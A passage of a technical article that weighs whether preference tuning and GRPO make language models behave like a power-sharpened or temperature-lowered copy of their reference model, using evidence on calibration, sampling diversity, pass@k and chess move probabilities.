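where S(y) is the sum of the reference model's next-token Rényi entropies along y. The power distribution predicts a = α and b = 0. Token temperature predicts a = α and b = α − 1, because dividing by the step normalisers adds (α − 1) · S(y) to the log-probability. A reward unrelated to either variable predicts a = 1 and b = 0, with scatter that the reward explains. (The order of the Rényi entropy has to match α, so the fit must try several values.)

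Length can distort the result when the tuned policy is not an exact power distribution. Suppose that the tuned model's responses have an average log-probability of −0.4 nats per token under the reference model and −0.1 under the tuned policy. If the responses differ mainly in length, plotting their total log-probabilities under the tuned policy against those under the reference model gives roughly a line with a slope of 0.25. A slope below 1 suggests that the model has become flatter, even though it has become far more certain. Comparing responses of similar length avoids most of this distortion.

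The reward can also imitate an exponent. For an optimal policy, the slope of log π on log p alone is

1 + Cov(r, log p) / (β · Var(log p))

Suppose half the responses are correct, correct ones average 2 nats more probable than wrong ones, and log p has a standard deviation of 5. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the slope is 1.2, even though the reward includes no bonus for typicality. Comparing responses of equal quality avoids this problem, if quality is measured independently of the reward model. Adding the learned reward to the regression would hide a typicality bonus, because the bonus is part of that reward.

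The measured exponent also depends on the text used to measure it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured it for students distilled from a power distribution with α = 4. At each position, they regressed the student's log-probabilities on the starting model's over the 200 most likely next tokens, then took the median slope. The student trained only on the sequence-level objective had a slope of 2.02 on its own text and 1.21 on the starting model's text. A student trained towards ordinary low temperature had a slope of 1.14, which hardly depended on which model wrote the text.

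These slopes are measured across next tokens, so even a perfect copy of the power distribution need not have a slope of 4. They still show that one tuned model can yield quite different exponents depending on the sample, and that a slope well below the training target may only mean that training stopped early.

### One temperature for multiple-choice answers

Some early evidence that RLHF acts like a change in temperature comes from calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on a policy tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. At ordinary temperature, the policy seemed badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, the same value for every evaluation, largely corrected this on several tests. The paper also cites an earlier finding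 that RLHF policies scored much like a lower-temperature reference model on a test of gender bias.

A restoring temperature of 2.5 suggests an exponent of about 2.5. If the reference model splits its probability 80–20 between two answers, an exponent of 2.5 changes the split to 97–3, and sampling at τ = 2.5 returns it to 80–20.

The result cannot distinguish token temperature from the power distribution, because both predict the same probabilities for one-token answers. In multiple-choice tests, the answer is a single letter, and *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) explains that the model's confidence comes from a softmax over the tokens for the permitted answers.

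The calibration result is also weak evidence for a power of either kind, because calibration averages over many questions and errors on individual questions can cancel. If both models favor the same option on a two-option question, some exponent always turns the reference model's probabilities into the tuned policy's. The sharpening claim is therefore informative only if the same exponent works across questions. The 2022 paper also cautions that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot repair.

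*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that RLHF models still favoured expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt at the highest temperatures available. This result alone is consistent with both accounts, since raising the temperature never reverses the ranking of next tokens. The paper's scores from a reward model are more informative. The OpenAssistant reward model gave plain statements a score of 4.03, statements with a marker of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86, although people relied on plain and confident statements about equally often (86% and 89% of the time). A reward like this changes the odds between phrasings based on style, and those changes need not follow the reference model's probabilities.

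### Opening words that lead to predictable text

Longer responses can help distinguish between the accounts, because different first tokens lead to different continuations. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how predictable Llama-2 and Llama-3 models are before and after tuning, using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens each time.

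Tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The reduction was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The untuned models had gone through neither instruction tuning nor RLHF, so these figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning leaves most of the model's behaviour intact and steers it towards stylistic openings, such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the untuned model could already produce. When they tested this by giving untuned models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, the branching factor dropped quickly.

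Token temperature has trouble explaining such a shift if a different opening was likelier under the untuned model, because it never moves a token ahead of a likelier one. The power distribution can, since "Sure" gains weight when the probability of what follows it is concentrated on a few continuations. A reward can also move "Sure" ahead if annotators like responses that begin by agreeing to help.

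Later tokens can help distinguish these explanations. A power distribution keeps sharpening to the end of the response. If tuning mainly selects an opening, the tuned and untuned models should give similar next-token probabilities after the same opening. The results of the experiment with supplied openings fit this second pattern somewhat better, but the branching factor may not have dropped all the way to the tuned model's level. Any such comparison must also use the same positions in the response, because Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response goes on.

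A more direct test would compare openings that are equally likely under the reference model. If the tuned policy is a power distribution, its log-odds between two such openings should equal α − 1 times the difference in the Rényi entropies of their continuations. If tuning raised the probability of openings that annotators dislike whenever those openings led to predictable text, a preference for style could not explain the increase.

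### Distributions that tuned models can describe but not sample

Recent tuned models can be far more concentrated than a restoring temperature of 2.5 would suggest. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to answering only B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

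On some of these tasks, the log-probability of the most likely answer was more than 14 nats above that of the next. Temperature divides this gap. A 70–30 split requires a gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85, so reducing 14 nats to that takes a temperature of nearly 17, and the programming interface allows at most 2. No finite temperature would produce a 50–50 split, because the gap would still be positive.

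Jang and colleagues also compared three open models with their untuned versions on five sampling tasks. They measured error as the total variation distance from the requested distribution.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Preference learning cannot be the whole cause. Public descriptions of Mistral's tuning mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage, the error rose from 0.236 to 0.321 with supervised fine-tuning, to 0.411 with DPO and to 0.442 with reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. DPO, the stage that learns from preferences, accounts for less than half of the total rise. Annotators' typicality bias might explain DPO's share of the rise, but supervised fine-tuning had already made the model worse at sampling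 before it was trained on preferences.

More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same untuned Qwen model on a huge amount of further text without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the untuned model's 0.203. Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from instruction tuning in steps. The error rose as they added more of the change, and kept rising when they added 25% more than the released model contains.

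The models retained their knowledge of the distribution after tuning. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities in one response, the average error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for repeated sampling. Any kind of sharpening could produce this difference. It makes a model more likely to give the single best description, "70% and 30%", but it also suppresses the less likely of the two answers that repeated sampling should produce.

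Raising the temperature recovers only part of what tuning removed, at least in the Qwen3 models that *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested. For Qwen3-8B, the Wasserstein distance from the requested distributions fell from 0.322 at a temperature of 1 to 0.252 at 3. Fine-tuning the model for the task reduced it to between 0.120 and 0.140 at ordinary temperature. This distance depends on how far probability has to move as well as how much, so these numbers are not comparable with those of Jang and colleagues.

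### Tuned models that are too varied

Some tuned models give more varied responses than the people they imitate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured diversity by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution q, this collision probability is Σq² = exp(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. They divided the model's collision probability by that of human responses, so the ratio is above one when the model's responses are less varied than people's and below one when they are more varied.

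They tested four instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen. On answers to three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. Exact matches are rare in computer programs, so they measured how similar the programs' structures were. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied.

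The over-varied programs are consistent with the claim that a tuned model is a sharpened copy of its reference model, because they were compared with human programs, not with the reference model's. If the collision probability were 0.5 for human programs, 0.2 for the reference model's and 0.4 for the tuned model's, the tuned model would be sharper than its reference and still more varied than people. The results do rule out a general rule that tuned models have too little diversity.

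Skobelev and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on a small sample can make a model's answers less diverse even without a reward, and that more data from the same population can undo the effect. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on a small number of human survey answers, its collision ratio on the US General Social Survey rose to 2.22. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratios for all four models on all three surveys came within 10% of the human level.

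Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduced the diversity of summaries but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following. This would be hard to reconcile with a single exponent that applied to every prompt.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a response when a program confirms that its answer is correct. No annotators compare the responses, so annotators' typicality bias cannot affect the reward. Any sharpening must come from a link between correctness and likelihood, or from the training algorithm.

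Karan and Du compared MATH500 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their power sampler and a version of the model tuned with GRPO. They scored each response by its average log-probability per token under the untuned model. The power samples scored higher than ordinary samples from that model but were still noticeably spread out, while the GRPO responses clustered tightly at the top of the range. Karan and Du note that Yue and colleagues (2025) had also found that reasoning after reinforcement learning is concentrated where the untuned model's likelihood is high.

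A sharpened copy should look like this, with GRPO resembling a power distribution whose exponent is larger than 4. But rewarding correctness would also raise likelihoods, because correct answers already tend to be more probable. The profiles also pool different problems and use averages per token instead of totals.

Much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model concerns pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that untuned models match or exceed their tuned versions when k is large, and He and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern. In Karan and Du's experiment, the GRPO model's pass@k levelled off as k grew. Power sampling had a higher pass@k than the GRPO model for every k above one, and a higher pass@k than the untuned model until their two curves met.

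The theoretical optimum cannot produce a fall in pass@k. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) uses the reward-tilted optimum to argue that GRPO can only reweight answers that the untuned model already gives. If the untuned model solves a problem with probability R, and correct answers earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy solves it with probability

R · e^(1/β) / (1 − R + R · e^(1/β))

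This is never below R, so pass@k cannot fall on any problem at any k. With β = 0.1, an accuracy of 1% becomes 99.6%, and an accuracy of one in a million becomes about 2%. Reweighting can make a solution that was almost never sampled appear in samples, which is one reason not to use "reweighting" and "sharpening" as synonyms. A power distribution favors responses only according to their probability, so a wrong response that is more probable than a correct one always becomes even more probable relative to it.

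A real fall in pass@k therefore means that training missed this optimum, or had a different one because developers left out the divergence penalty. Sharpening can explain such a fall on problems where a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. But power sampling did not lower pass@k in Karan and Du's test. On this measure, the GRPO model does not resemble their sampler's output at α = 4, although a larger exponent or a sampler run to convergence might have given a different curve.

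The declines are also sometimes too small to interpret. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO raised the accuracy of a single sampled response from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, depending on the training problems. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untuned model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. The paper interprets this as sharpening, since the model came to reliably solve problems that it used to solve only occasionally. The reward-tilted optimum would also produce this change. The untuned model left only two problems unsolved, so the test could reveal almost no new abilities.

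The question is hard to settle with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, citing Shao and colleagues (2025), point out that this model improves even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. Such rewards cannot favour correct answers, so the improvement must have another cause. GRPO's reported bias towards already probable responses is one possible explanation, but better formatting of answers could also contribute.

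Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested whether further sharpening helps models after reinforcement learning. GRPO had raised this model's MATH500 accuracy from 50.25% to 64.00%, and distilling towards a power distribution afterwards added 9.25 points. A version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that its developers had already tuned with verified rewards gained nothing from a temperature of 1/4, but gained 4.4 points from the distillation, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.9. Further sharpening evidently still helped these models after reinforcement learning, but the results do not show what form of policy reinforcement learning had produced.

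### A fitted exponent in chess

Chess makes it possible to measure an exponent because each position has few legal moves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human games and then on artificial reasoning traces, which are sequences of moves that the model considers before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct. For a 50-million-parameter model, they estimated the probability of each legal move by averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces.

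They then measured how well a power of the supervised model's move probabilities matches the GRPO model's. The table gives the single exponent that fits best across all positions and shows how much of the difference between the two models it removes, as a share. The last two columns come from a separate regression of log-probabilities, after subtracting each position's average.

| GRPO steps | Best exponent | Share explained | Slope | R² |
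|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 3% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 250 | 1.27 | 16% | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| 750 | 1.35 | 17% | 1.13 | 0.56 |

GRPO sharpened the model on average, but a single exponent explains only about a sixth of the change. R² was already low after just 50 steps, when the slope was still about one, which suggests that some of the scatter is noise from the limited number of traces. When Shen and colleagues let the exponent differ between positions, it explained about half of the change at a typical position. The middle half of these exponents ran from 1.14 to 2.81. Saying that the exponent varies this much between positions is a much weaker claim than saying that the model is a sharpened copy.

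The choice of reference model matters here too. The best exponent for going from the pretrained model to the supervised one was 0.57, so supervised training had flattened the move probabilities. Comparing the final model with the pretrained one would have mixed this flattening with the later sharpening.

The poor fit is evidence against a common power of the move probabilities, but weaker evidence against a power distribution over complete responses, because a complete response includes the reasoning and many reasoning traces can lead to the same move. Suppose the supervised model chooses each of two moves half the time, reaching the first by a single trace and the second by ten equally likely traces. With α = 2, a power distribution over complete responses gives the first move a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and the second a weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so the first move's probability rises from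 50% to 91%. Any power of the move probabilities alone would leave the split at 50–50. Testing the sequence-level account would require the probabilities of whole traces together with their moves.

Changes in entropy suggest that the reward shaped the policy more than a general sharpening did. The entropy of the move choice fell from 1.37 to 0.71 nats, or from about 3.9 effective moves to 2.0, while the per-token entropy of the reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. A lower temperature at every token should normally have made the reasoning much more predictable too. This difference fits the reward, which depended on the moves and not on the wording of the reasoning.

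The effect of training also depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the supervised model already ranked among its top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. Raising the move probabilities to a power could not do this, because it preserves their ranking. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move, and the correct move was still unlikely after supervised training. By the end of GRPO, the correct move was the model's most likely move.

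Shen and colleagues compare these results with a literature that is divided. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues (2025) report sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failure on others. The chess results can be explained without new skills in that sense, because the starting model gave the correct moves some probability, and a reward can greatly increase a small probability.

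GRPO also made some mistakes more common. On the harder puzzles, it increasingly raised the probability of the wrong move that was most likely under the supervised model, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Sharpening would have the same effect, but in the reward-tilted optimum the probability of a wrong first move can only fall or stay the same, because a solution that starts with one earns no reward.
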